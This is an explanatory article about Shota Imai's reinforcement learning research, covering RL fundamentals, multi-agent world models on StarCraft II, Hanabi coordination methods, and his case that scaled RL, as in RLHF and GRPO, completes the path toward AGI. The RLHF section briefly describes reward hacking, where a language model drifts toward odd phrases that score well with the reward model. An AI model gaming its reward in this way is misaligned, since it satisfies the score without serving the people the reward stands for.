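# Shota Imai's reinforcement learning research and his case for its role in future AI

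## Who is Shota Imai, and what is the reinforcement learning he studies and teaches?

Shota Imai (今井翔太, born 1994) is a Japanese artificial intelligence researcher, author and lecturer. He specializes in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and learns to increase its total reward. He received his doctorate from the University of Tokyo in March 2024 and founded a company, GenesisAI, four months later. He also argues publicly that AI needs large-scale RL in addition to pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection.

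RL is much older than today's chatbots. Most people first heard of it through programs that beat professional Go and shogi (Japanese chess) players, and developers have since used it in training ChatGPT, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, an introduction by another University of Tokyo laboratory, the Harada-Kurose-Mukuta Lab.

### Career

Imai came to AI from competitive gaming. In his slides for a June 2025 lecture, *生成AIで世界はこう変わる* ("How Generative AI Will Change the World"), which Japan's Ministry of Finance hosts on its website, he describes himself as a former gamer who reached seventh place in the world in some games. He writes that competing at that level made him feel the limits of the human brain, which turned him towards AI. He doesn't name the games or give the years, so the ranking is his own unverified claim.

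He earned his doctorate in engineering in the laboratory of Yutaka Matsuo, one of Japan's best-known AI researchers. The Matsuo Lab belongs to a department of technology management and combines research with company-building to an unusual degree. 松尾研究室's *人工知能の研究とスタートアップのエコシステム作り* (2020), the lab's introduction to itself, gives equal rank to research on AI and deep learning and to the creation of a start-up ecosystem around the university. The lab then had 17 doctoral students, 10 master's students and 3 undergraduates. Its main research aim was to build world models (learned simulations with which a system can predict what will happen next), and it listed deep RL among its other subjects, along with image recognition, language processing and generative models. A graduate who starts a company within months of the degree is therefore doing something the lab encourages.

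Since 2025 Imai has also been a visiting professor at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST), in his home prefecture of Ishikawa. The flyer for a talk he gave there on 14 February 2025 includes a short biography (JAIST, 2025). The biography matches his own account of his birthplace, laboratory and degree, and it describes his research as RL, "especially" multi-agent RL, in which several agents learn and act in the same environment. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so the match is weak confirmation. The flyer lists only his company title, which suggests that he became a visiting professor after the talk.

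Much of Imai's work since his doctorate has been public explanation. He says his book on generative AI, which has the same title as the lecture, has sold 100,000 copies. He also lists an April 2025 appearance before the Diet, Japan's parliament, as an expert witness on a bill concerning the chipmaker Rapidus, a place on an education ministry expert panel, and a Nippon TV programme in May 2024. When his slides cover the training of recent language models, he adds "Imai's specialty" in brackets after the term for reinforcement learning.

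Anyone looking up his papers needs to be careful with the name. Science Tokyo's staff profile *IMAI SHOTA*, updated in April 2026, is almost certainly about a namesake, because that researcher works in nano-sensing and at a different Tokyo university.

### How reinforcement learning works

In RL, an *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, such as a robot or a game-playing program, and the *environment* is everything it acts on. Dingle (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning 1*, a university lecture on AI for computer games, describes the basic model as a loop. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's current *state* and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which is a single number. The loop repeats until the game ends or the task is complete.

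山下 and 平川 (Yamashita and Hirakawa) of Chubu University use a maze as an example in *深層強化学習と活用するためのコツ*, a lecture on deep RL and how to use it. The state is the agent's position in the maze, and an action is a move to a neighbouring square. The reward could be 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other move. The agent isn't told the route and has to find one by trial and error.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. A policy can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action. Either way, the agent needs a measure of success that looks beyond the next move, since almost every move in the maze earns nothing. That measure is the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

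G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount*, a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that needs three moves to reach the exit has a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, while one that takes ten moves has a return of about 0.39. The discount gives shorter routes higher returns without a separate rule about speed. It also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. At this discount, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

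Returns can vary between attempts because the environment or the policy may involve chance, so RL methods work with average, or expected, returns. Watanabe (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the *value* of a state as the expected return from that state under a given policy, and the *action-value* as the expected return after taking a particular action there and then following the policy. Researchers write the action-value as Q(s, a), for state s and action a. An agent that knew the true action-values of the best possible policy could act optimally without further learning by taking the action with the highest action-value in each state.

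#### Q-learning

The agent does not know these numbers at the start. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a way to estimate them from experience. In the maze, under the best policy, the last square before the exit has a value of 1, the square before that 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. Each value is the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next square. Q-learning uses this relation to correct its guesses one step at a time:

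Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The new state is s′, and "max" picks out the highest current estimate among the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the difference between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before. The *step size* α (alpha) sets how much of that difference goes into the new estimate.

Suppose the old estimate is 0, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, the best estimate in the next state is 2 and the step size is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. This is 2.8 above the old estimate, and the update adds a tenth of that difference, so the new estimate is 0.28. If the same thing happens again, the estimate rises to 0.532. It takes 22 updates in total to come within 10% of 2.8. The learning is deliberately slow so that, when rewards are partly random, the estimate averages over many attempts instead of jumping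 to the latest result.

Most of the estimates are wrong at the start of learning, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may find one long route to the exit and never try another. Piastra's 2025–26 university course, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore builds *exploration* into the first step of the algorithm: the agent picks an action at random with a certain probability, written as the Greek letter epsilon, and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. This is the *epsilon-greedy* rule. With an epsilon of 0.1 and four possible moves, the agent takes the move with the highest estimate 92.5% of the time, because a random choice sometimes lands on it too. Exploration reduces reward in the short run. How much to allow is a long-standing problem in the field, and a fixed percentage is a crude answer.

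The simplest form of Q-learning stores its estimates in a table. A maze of 100 squares with four moves needs only 400 entries. A greyscale screen of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades has 256 to the power of 7,056 possible pictures, more than any table can hold. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, which takes the state as input and gives an estimate for every action, even in states that did not come up in training. The best-known early example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind's researchers used in 2015 to train agents to play Atari games from the screen image.

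When a network learns from its own estimates, using data from behaviour that differs from the policy it is learning about, those estimates can grow without limit. Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad". DQN's designers reduced the problem partly by storing past experience and training on random samples of it.

#### Policy gradients

Another family of methods adjusts the policy directly. The policy is now a neural network with adjustable numbers θ (theta), and it gives a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. After trying an action, the training procedure changes the network as follows:

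θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

G is the return that followed the action, and b is the *baseline*, the return expected in that state. The last term is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. If the return was higher than expected, G − b is positive and the action becomes more likely, whereas a lower return makes G − b negative and the action less likely.

For example, a policy might choose between two actions with equal probability, with one adjustable score for each action and a step size of 0.1. The agent expects a return of 2, tries the first action and gets 3. The probability of that action rises from 50% to about 52.5%. If the return had been 1, it would have fallen to about 47.5%. A single result is weak evidence of whether an action was good, since luck may have produced it, so practical methods average over many attempts. Many also train a second network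 to supply the baseline. In this arrangement, called *actor-critic*, the actor is the policy and the critic estimates the values.

Policy gradients matter for the later argument because a language model already has the form of a policy. Its state is the text so far, its actions are the possible next pieces of text, and the model assigns each a probability.

#### The contrast with pretraining

The same network learns quite differently in pretraining. According to the Harada-Kurose-Mukuta Lab, conventional machine learning starts with a dataset prepared in advance, while RL starts with an environment for trial and error and a function that scores behaviour. In *RL Basics*, Liu lists three differences between RL and ordinary supervised learning, and all three also apply to pretraining.

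One difference is that an RL agent's actions affect the data it sees next, whereas a collection of web text stays the same however badly a model predicts it. A poor policy therefore also collects poor data, so an agent that never leaves one corner of the maze learns nothing about the rest.

The feedback in RL is also less direct. In pretraining, every position in a text has a known right answer, which is the word that came next. An RL agent often learns only whether things turned out well. A game of Go may run to 200 moves and end in a single result, and the training procedure has to work out which moves deserve credit for it.

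Finally, the objective is performance over the long run, so a move that loses something now can still be the right one. An agent that learns from results can in principle find strategies that no human example contains, which is an advantage over pretraining. But agents learn whatever earns the reward, so a designer who rewards the wrong thing will get the wrong behaviour.

### Teaching in Japanese

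Imai dates his RL teaching from 2020, when he was still a student. The first RL entry on his list is the Matsuo Lab's deep RL course, part of a series on applied deep learning. The public course record of TRAIL, the lab's robotics subgroup, fits this date. Its *Robot Learning* page lists two short deep RL seminars, a summer school in 2020 and a spring seminar in 2021, but it doesn't name the lecturers, so it doesn't confirm that Imai was involved. The group's course menu places the deep RL seminar after "DL Basic" and before a course on world models, which suggests an audience that already knows how neural networks learn.

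Courses at this level tend to cover topics in a similar order. *Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2024), a set of lectures for a machine learning summer school in Okinawa, starts with the formal model of states, actions and rewards, then covers methods that learn values from experience before introducing neural networks, DQN, policy gradients and actor-critic methods. Imai's syllabus may differ in detail.

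The order comes largely from one textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which Zhang also recommends to students. *Reinforcement Learning, second edition* treats RL as a computational approach to learning in which an agent tries to maximise its total reward in a complex and uncertain environment. It first covers problems small enough to solve with tables, then extends the same ideas to cases that need approximation, and ends with applications and links to psychology and neuroscience. It is a university text that assumes some knowledge of probability and calculus. Imai lists its Japanese edition under his translations but does not specify his share of the work, so he may have translated only part of the book.

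The G-Kentei textbook is for a much wider audience. The G-Kentei (G for "generalist") is a Japanese exam in AI and deep learning for people who need to understand the technology at work but may not build it. According to TAC's *更新版 G検定の試験概要* (2026), a notice from a publisher of exam guides, anyone may enter, there are six rounds in 2026, and the online version has about 145 questions in 100 minutes. That allows about 41 seconds per question, which is enough time to recognise what Q-learning or a policy is but hardly enough to derive anything. Imai lists the third edition of the official textbook among the books he has written, again without saying which chapters are his. The book covers RL as one subject among many.

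His other teaching is less specialized. From 2020 to 2022 he taught AI seminars at the Matsuo Lab's summer school for *kosen*, the technical colleges that Japanese students can enter at 15. In 2025 he taught on a University of Tokyo course about AI and management. He has also lectured at Nagoya University, the University of Electro-Communications and JAIST.

By his own count, Imai has been involved in the AI education of more than 10,000 people. This figure covers AI in general, not only RL, and may include courses he shared with others. In 2020, when his listed teaching begins, the whole Matsuo Lab reported a cumulative total of 3,000 or more people, so most of his 10,000 probably came later or from outside the lab. This is plausible because interest in AI grew quickly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

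## What has Imai worked on in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how do the methods work?

Imai's research is much narrower than his teaching. He has published few research papers, and the best documented is a 2023 journal article on how a team of agents can learn from less experience. It appeared six months before he received his doctorate, so it was probably part of his doctoral work. He has also explained other people's research in a Matsuo Lab seminar on multi-agent RL and theory of mind, the ability to infer what another agent knows, believes or intends.

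Imai seems to have published little in the field since. The first ten reinforcement learning papers on the Matsuo Lab's publication list date from 2025 and 2026, and he is not an author of any of them.

### Why learning together is hard

*Adaptive Design of Role Differentiation by Division of Reward Function* (2010), a paper on how agents can divide up roles, lists concurrent learning, credit assignment and partial observation as obstacles for a team of learning agents, and all three still shape the field.

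Concurrent learning is a problem because each agent is part of the others' environment. Suppose two robots choose between a left and a right door, and both get a reward of 1 if they pick different doors and 0 if they collide. For the first robot, the value of going left is the probability that the second goes right. If that probability is 80%, going left is worth 0.8. If the second robot then learns to go right only 20% of the time, going left is worth 0.2, even though the task is the same.

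Q-learning's running average then includes results from when the partner behaved differently. Stored experience, which helped to stabilise DQN, goes out of date for the same reason. The robots can also collide, both decide to switch, and collide again. Researchers call the problem of learning alongside a partner whose behaviour keeps changing *non-stationarity*. Niedziółka-Domański, in *A Case for Decentralized Model-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as severe when agents train separately at the same time.

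Credit assignment is hard for a single agent and harder for a team with a shared reward, because the team also has to work out whose actions earned it. An agent that does nothing while its teammates win gets the same reward as they do. If the reward is the sum of ten agents' contributions, which vary independently and by similar amounts, it has ten times the variance of a single contribution. An agent then needs roughly ten times as many attempts to detect the effect of its own choices.

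Partial observation means that each agent sees only some of what matters. A soldier in a strategy game who sees no enemies can't tell whether they are dead or out of range, and the right move may depend on which is true. Agents therefore need to remember some of what they saw earlier, and it helps if they can guess what their teammates have seen.

A single central controller would avoid much of this, but the number of joint actions it must choose from grows quickly with the number of units. Five units with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. The controller also needs every unit's observations at every moment, which may be impossible outside a simulator.

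A common compromise is *centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE). During training, the learning procedure can use information about the whole situation. Afterwards, each agent acts only on what it sees. One simple version, value decomposition, learns a separate action-value for each agent and adds them up:

Q_team = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂)

Here o₁ and o₂ are the two agents' observations, and a₁ and a₂ are their actions. Training adjusts the sum to match the team's return. If the first agent values attacking at 3 and retreating at 1, and the second values them at 0.5 and 2, the first attacks and the second retreats. Their total of 5 is the highest available, and they reach it without exchanging messages.

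The sum can't represent every situation. In the two-door problem, "left, right" and "right, left" should each be worth 1, so their totals add up to 2. "Left, left" and "right, right" should each be worth 0, so their totals add up to 0. But both pairs contain the same four individual values, so they must add up to the same number. No choice of values works, because the value of each robot's action depends on what the other does. More flexible methods combine the values in other ways, but they are usually harder to train.

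### Imai's paper

CTDE also needs a lot of data. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Model Mediator in Dynamic Multi-Agent Environment*, Imai, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) observe that these methods need a great deal of interaction with the environment even to match very simple hand-written rules. To address this, they use *model-based* RL, in which agents do part of their practice inside a learned world model.

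In general, agents first act in the real environment and record what happens. A neural network then learns from these records to predict the next state and reward. Finally, the agents train on sequences that the network generates, which requires computation but no further real interaction. However, prediction errors build up over a sequence. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time gets all 20 steps of a sequence right only about two thirds of the time, and agents may learn to exploit its mistakes.

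For a team of agents, the model must predict what each agent would see as well as the overall state, because each agent's policy acts on its own observation. This is especially difficult when visibility and the number of agents change during a task, which is the case Imai and his co-authors chose. When an enemy enters a unit's sight range, its position and health suddenly appear in that unit's observation. When a unit dies, its observations stop. The few earlier studies had worked with looser restrictions on the number of agents and on how far they could see.

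The paper's solution is a model with a global part that predicts the central state, local parts that predict the individual agents' observations, and a "model mediator" that connects the two levels. Without a connection, the predictions could contradict each other. For example, the global part might predict that an enemy is dead while a local part predicts that an agent still sees it alive. Agents trained on contradictory predictions would learn to respond to situations that can't occur.

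Imai and colleagues added this model to an existing CTDE method and tested it on the strategy game StarCraft II. In the "micromanagement" tasks, agents control individual units in small battles and don't have to build bases or run an economy. The system learned an effective policy with fewer interactions than it would have needed without the model. This doesn't imply that the finished team fights better than one with more training. The result also comes from a simulator, where extra battles are fairly easy to run. Needing fewer interactions would matter more with physical robots, but a robot's observations are also much messier than a game's.

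Other researchers have since worked on the same problem with newer tools. *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models* (2024) uses the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The method turns the agents' experience into a sequence of discrete symbols and learns to predict what comes next. One component models what happens around each agent, and another combines information from across the team, a division similar to Imai's. On StarCraft battles, the system learned from less data than strong methods without a world model and performed better overall.

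*Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Joint State-Action Learned Embeddings* (2026), from McGill University, proposes learning compact numerical summaries of states and actions together, again to reduce the data that agents need. Niedziółka-Domański (2026) drops centralised training and found that agents that learned their own models, with no access to global information, performed about as well as a leading CTDE method. If that holds up on harder tasks, learned models may partly replace the global information that Imai's approach relies on.

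### Hanabi, a game about what others know

Imai's seminar covered a different way to handle partial observation, in which agents learn from one another's behaviour. He gave it on 17 September, and the year must be 2020 or later because the newest of the three papers he explained came out in December 2019.

The first, *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster, Chandar and colleagues, 2019), proposes a cooperative card game as a test for AI. Hanabi has two to five players, who hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's hand but their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team has to build up each colour in order from 1, and earns a point for every card played correctly, up to 25.

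On each turn a player must play a card, discard a card, or spend one of eight tokens on a hint. If a played card doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and in the benchmark, losing all three makes the score zero. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches it. Discarding a card or completing a colour recovers a token, but the team must avoid discarding too many cards it still needs.

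Hints are scarce. A two-player team that scores 25 can give fewer than 30 in the whole game, barely one for each card it plays, and it takes two hints to establish both a card's colour and its number. One hint can cover several cards, which helps, but good players mostly make up for the shortage by inferring each other's intentions. If a teammate uses a hint token to point out a single red card, that card is probably playable now, because there would otherwise be little reason to mention it. The literal message was only "this is red", and the player uses theory of mind to infer the rest from why the teammate sent it.

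### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Foerster, Song, Hughes and colleagues (2019) made this kind of inference explicit in the *Bayesian Action Decoder* (BAD). The method keeps a *public belief*, which consists of probabilities for the hidden cards based only on information available to everyone. All players can therefore calculate the same belief, whatever they see privately.

Before each move, the method uses the public belief to choose a plan for the player whose turn it is. The plan specifies an action for every set of cards the player might see. The player then takes the action that matches the cards they actually see. The teammates don't see all of those cards, but they know the plan, so they can rule out any cards that would have led to a different action.

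Suppose Aiko holds one unknown card, equally likely to be a red 1, a blue 1, a red 2 or a blue 2, and only the 1s are playable. Ken can see the card. The plan tells Ken to hint at the colour if the card is a 1 and to discard otherwise. If Ken says "red", Aiko knows the card is a red 1, though the hint didn't mention a number. If Ken discards, Aiko learns the card is a 2, though Ken gave no hint. Both inferences follow from Bayes' rule, which scales the probability of each possible card in proportion to how likely that card made Ken's action.

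Real Hanabi has far too many possible hands for an exact calculation, so BAD treats the hidden cards as roughly independent, then repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to make them consistent. A neural network trained with policy gradients produces the plans. In two-player games, BAD averaged 23.92 out of 25 points under the benchmark's scoring, compared with about 20.6 for a standard deep Q-learning agent and about 23 for the best hand-written two-player program. The method is complicated, and the reported results cover only two-player games.

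### The Simplified Action Decoder

Hu and Foerster (2019) wanted the benefit of these inferences without tracking a public belief. Their *Simplified Action Decoder* (SAD) uses Q-learning and a network with memory, which can learn what a teammate's actions mean. Exploration makes this learning harder because a random action carries no information about what the teammate saw, and the observer can't tell which actions were random.

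Suppose a card is playable with probability 1/2. A partner who can see it has two possible actions and intends to take the first if the card is playable and the second if it isn't. During training, however, the partner ignores this rule half the time and picks an action at random.

If the card is playable, the partner takes the first action on purpose half the time and by chance another quarter of the time, which makes 0.75. If it isn't playable, the first action happens only by chance, with probability 0.25. An agent that sees the first action can therefore conclude:

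P(playable | first action) = (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75

A perfectly clear signal now leaves a 25% chance of error. If playing the card gains one point and a mistake loses the equivalent of three, the expected gain is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so acting on the signal is no better than ignoring it. If the agent ignores the signal, its partner has no reason to learn to send it. A convention that would benefit both agents can therefore fail to develop.

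SAD solves this by showing the observer, during training, both the action the partner took and the *greedy* action it would have taken without exploring. In the example, the greedy action is "playable" only if the card is playable, so seeing it raises the probability that the card is playable from 0.75 to 1. The partner can still explore freely, because its random moves no longer hide its greedy action.

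The extra information is legitimate because training is centralised, as in Imai's own paper. After training, the agents stop exploring, so each agent's action is its greedy action and the observer needs no extra channel during real play.

BAD avoids the same problem in a more cumbersome way. It explores by varying the plan with random numbers that all players share, so everyone still knows which plan is in use. SAD drops the explicit probabilities and instead passes one additional action to the other players, which takes only a small change to an ordinary Q-learning system. With two players it averaged about 24.1 points, only slightly more than BAD, but it worked for every team size and averaged about 23 with five players.

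### Playing with strangers

Those scores come from *self-play*, in which an agent learns and plays with copies of itself. The copies can settle on any convention. One pair may use "red" to mean "play your newest card", while another uses it to mean "discard your oldest". Either pair can score almost perfectly, but if they swap partners, they will quickly lose lives.

Hu, Lerer, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2020) measured how serious this is in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. SAD agents averaged about 24 with their own partners, but only about 2.5 with agents from separate training runs of the same algorithm. With human partners, they averaged about 9. The agents had become very good at reading one particular partner, but the skill didn't carry over to others, so it is hard to call it theory of mind in the human sense.

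Other-play addresses the cause by shuffling the colours differently for each partner during training. Red for one agent may be blue for the other, so agents can't rely on a secret meaning for "red" but can still use conventions that treat all colours alike. This raised the average with human partners to nearly 16. But the method only removes conventions that depend on interchangeable labels, and designers have to know in advance which labels those are.

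Recent research has focused on this weakness. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei, Reymond and colleagues (2025) described the game to their RL agent in text. This single agent can play in games of two to five players and cooperate with agents trained by other methods. Dizdarević, Hammond, Gessler and colleagues (2025) built the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, in which new agents play with simulated human players trained on a large collection of human games. They released only 3,079 of those games, to encourage methods that can cooperate with people without large amounts of human data.

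Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people cooperate, but usually not on playing Hanabi. Ramesh and colleagues (2026) tested 17 of them in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. With help in keeping track of what each player could deduce, the strongest averaged more than 15 points, while experienced people and specialist agents scored above 20. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may be smaller now.

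When Ramesh and his co-authors paired different language models, the teams' scores fell between those each model got when playing with copies of itself, without a collapse like SAD's. This is likely because the models learned from similar human text and so share many expectations about what a hint means. The language models play worse than SAD but are much easier to team up with. RL on annotated Hanabi games more than doubled a small model's score, while supervised training raised it by only about a fifth.

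## Why does Imai call reinforcement learning the last piece on the way to AGI?

Imai trained agents to play StarCraft in his experiments, but his public case for RL is about language models. He made it most fully at Japan's Ministry of Finance on 25 June 2025, where he presented the scaling of RL in a slide title as the last piece on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence). By AGI he means AI that can do everything people can do. He argues that larger training runs gave models knowledge but not the ability to think through hard problems or carry out long plans, and that RL then supplied both abilities.

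### The argument

Imai spreads the argument over six slides. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Performance rises predictably with more data, more computation and a larger network.
2. The resulting models knew a great deal but failed at problems that need thought, and more training of the same kind may not fix this.
3. Developers first used RL to adjust a model's outputs, for example to make them more ethical. They now use it to raise the model's core ability.
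4. OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Deep Research (an agent that searches the web and writes reports) all rely on large-scale RL.
5. This training brought out reasoning and long-term planning, which learning from examples alone had not produced.

He concludes that AI may come to automate most human work.

The regularity in the first premise is called a *scaling law*. Imai cites a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation used in training. With their exponent of about 0.05, ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Imai writes that performance rises "without limit" under this law, but the computation needed for each further gain also rises without limit.

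His evidence that RL made a difference comes mostly from exams. He reports that the new models score 91% on Japan's common university entrance test and 80% to 90% on the University of Tokyo's own exam. He also says that o3 solved "many" problems from a set by leading mathematicians. "Many" was generous, since OpenAI reported that o3 solved about a quarter of them when it announced the model in December 2024. Later models have done far better.

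The claim about planning is based on agents. In *What RL Means for Agents*, Brown (2025) also uses Deep Research as an example of RL applied to a whole task, including tool use. A web search earns no reward by itself, but training makes searches more likely if they tend to lead to better reports.

These premises support the view that RL was a missing piece, but Imai offers no separate argument that it was the last one. He is more careful in his closing slide, where he expects agents to automate most work that takes place entirely in digital space. That leaves out nursing, construction and much else.

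### How RLHF adjusts a model

The two uses of RL in Imai's third premise differ mainly in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from people's preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy, optimal control and recent AI research. Researchers developed it mainly for goals that are hard to specify. For example, most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer.

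The *Introduction* to Manning's edition of the book divides the process into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a *reward model*. Finally, they use RL to optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

The reward model is necessary because people can't check every answer during training, as Okuda (2025) explains in *仕組みからわかる大規模言語モデル*, a Japanese introduction to how language models work. It is a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. If people preferred answer A to answer B, its training minimises this loss:

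loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ (sigma) is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The further A's score is above B's, the smaller the loss. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69, so a loss above 0.69 means the reward model has wrongly scored B above A.

Okuda gives an example with three answers that people ranked A, B, C. At first the losses for the three pairs are 0.74, 0.80 and 0.74, so the reward model has every pair in the wrong order. After some training it scores the answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The losses fall to 0.60 for A against B, 0.40 for A against C and 0.47 for B against C, and their average drops from 0.76 to 0.49. The losses depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them.

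The language model then learns to earn high scores, but with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of:

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

The current model assigns the answer a probability of π(y|x), the original model assigned it π₀(y|x), and β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1. An answer that scores 2.0 and has become twice as likely as before loses about 0.07, which leaves 1.93. An answer that scores 2.2 but has become a thousand times as likely loses about 0.69, which leaves 1.51, so training favours the answer with the lower score.

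The penalty is there because the reward model only roughly approximates human judgement. It was trained on comparisons between fairly ordinary answers, so its scores for unusual text may be meaningless. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards odd phrases that score well but that no reader would like, which is an example of *reward hacking*.

The formula also shows why Imai can describe this use of RL as adjustment. RLHF of this kind mostly changes how likely a model is to give each of the answers it could already give. The best policy under the formula multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, if two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.2 higher, it ends up about seven times as likely as the other. An answer that the original model would never give keeps a probability of zero.

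### How verifiable rewards raise ability

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result. The reward can then be 1 for a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training with this kind of *verifiable reward* doesn't need human judges or a reward model that imitates them.

DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and an automatic check gives each one a reward. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

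advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Suppose one answer out of four is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. A policy-gradient update then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Capping how far any probability can move in one update keeps training stable.

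GRPO uses the group average as the baseline. An actor-critic method would need a second network to estimate the baseline, and with a large language model that network may be about as big as the model itself. GRPO estimates it from a few extra answers instead, which saves a lot of memory.

If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works best on problems that the model sometimes solves. If the model has a 5% chance on each attempt, about 81% of groups of four will contain no right answer. With groups of 16 the figure falls to 44%, but training has to generate four times as much text. A model that never finds the answer gets no signal, so this kind of RL depends on pretraining having made the model able to solve the problem at least occasionally.

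GRPO can also lengthen a model's thinking without any reward for length. If answers that include checking the work are right more often, they will have positive advantages more often, and the model will learn to check its work more. Imai describes an "Aha moment" in which the model starts to write things like "wait, wait, I've got it" and its thinking suddenly improves. The learning signal behind such moments is very coarse because every word of an answer shares one advantage. A mistake in the middle of a successful solution is reinforced as much as the step that corrected it, so useful habits stand out only over a great many problems.

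The change in reward helps explain why the role of RL could change. A reward model becomes less reliable as answers become less like the ones people compared, so developers have to limit how far training changes the language model. A correct calculation is still correct when it looks nothing like a human solution, so training can go on for much longer before the reward stops being useful. Imai's phrase "core ability" covers more than mathematics and code, though, and most other work cannot be checked as easily or as exactly.

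### Silver's case for reinforcement learning

To support the turn to RL, Imai quotes David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo. The quotation is from "Towards Superhuman Intelligence", Silver's talk at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2024. In Imai's Japanese version, Silver says that AI has needed the data people created on the internet, but the good data has run out. He then asks whether there is a new scaling law, and says the approach that scales is, "of course", RL. Silver also showed the audience a way to use RL to discover better RL algorithms, according to the host of TalkRL's *David Silver @ RCL 2024*, an interview from the conference.

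Silver and Sutton (2025) make this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from experience rather than human examples. Richard Sutton also co-wrote the RL textbook that Imai worked on in Japanese. The appeal, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, is that human text is finite while experience is unlimited, since an agent can always make another attempt.

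A model can make any number of attempts, but as the GRPO example shows, it learns from one only if there is a reliable reward and some chance of success. RL therefore replaces the need for more text with a need for more tasks that are checkable and neither too easy nor too hard. Go supplies such tasks automatically, because the rules decide who won and a copy of the program is always an equal opponent, but running a company or caring for a patient does not.

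Silver and Imai also differ on where RL belongs. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025), Silver contrasts language models, which depend on human data and feedback, with systems such as AlphaZero, which surpassed people without prior human knowledge. He has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the AlphaZero approach. Sequoia Capital, an investor, says in its announcement *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is scaling RL without pretraining or any human data.

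Imai's examples are all models that developers pretrained on human text and then improved with RL. He sees RL as completing this approach, whereas Silver wants to abandon it and start again. Imai can therefore cite Silver to support the premise that RL scales, but not the idea that RL is the last piece and the others are already in place.

### Is scale enough?

Imai's slides seem to contradict each other on whether scaling is enough. When he introduces scaling laws, he writes that large-scale training of huge models, or simply giving them longer to think, can solve most problems of intelligence. He adds that difficult theory and clever algorithms may not be important. Four slides later, he writes that scaling up training may not be enough for problems that need thought.

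The remark about longer thinking removes part of the contradiction. Imai calls this *inference-time scaling*, where inference means using a model after training. His later doubt concerns only larger training runs, so he can consistently believe that scale solves most problems if scale includes thinking time.

But extra time helps only a model that can use it well. For example, a model can use the time to answer the same question repeatedly and take the majority answer. Suppose it is right 60% of the time on a certain type of yes-or-no question, and its attempts are independent. A majority vote over 25 attempts is then right about 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to about 15%. Reasoning models mostly write one long solution instead of voting, but the extra length still helps only if they correct more mistakes than they add.

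RL gives a model those habits, so inference-time scaling can't replace it in the argument. This makes Imai's remark about clever algorithms hard to defend, because switching from predicting text to learning from rewards is itself a change of algorithm. He partly concedes this on the next slide, where he notes in brackets that researchers' ingenuity also played a part.

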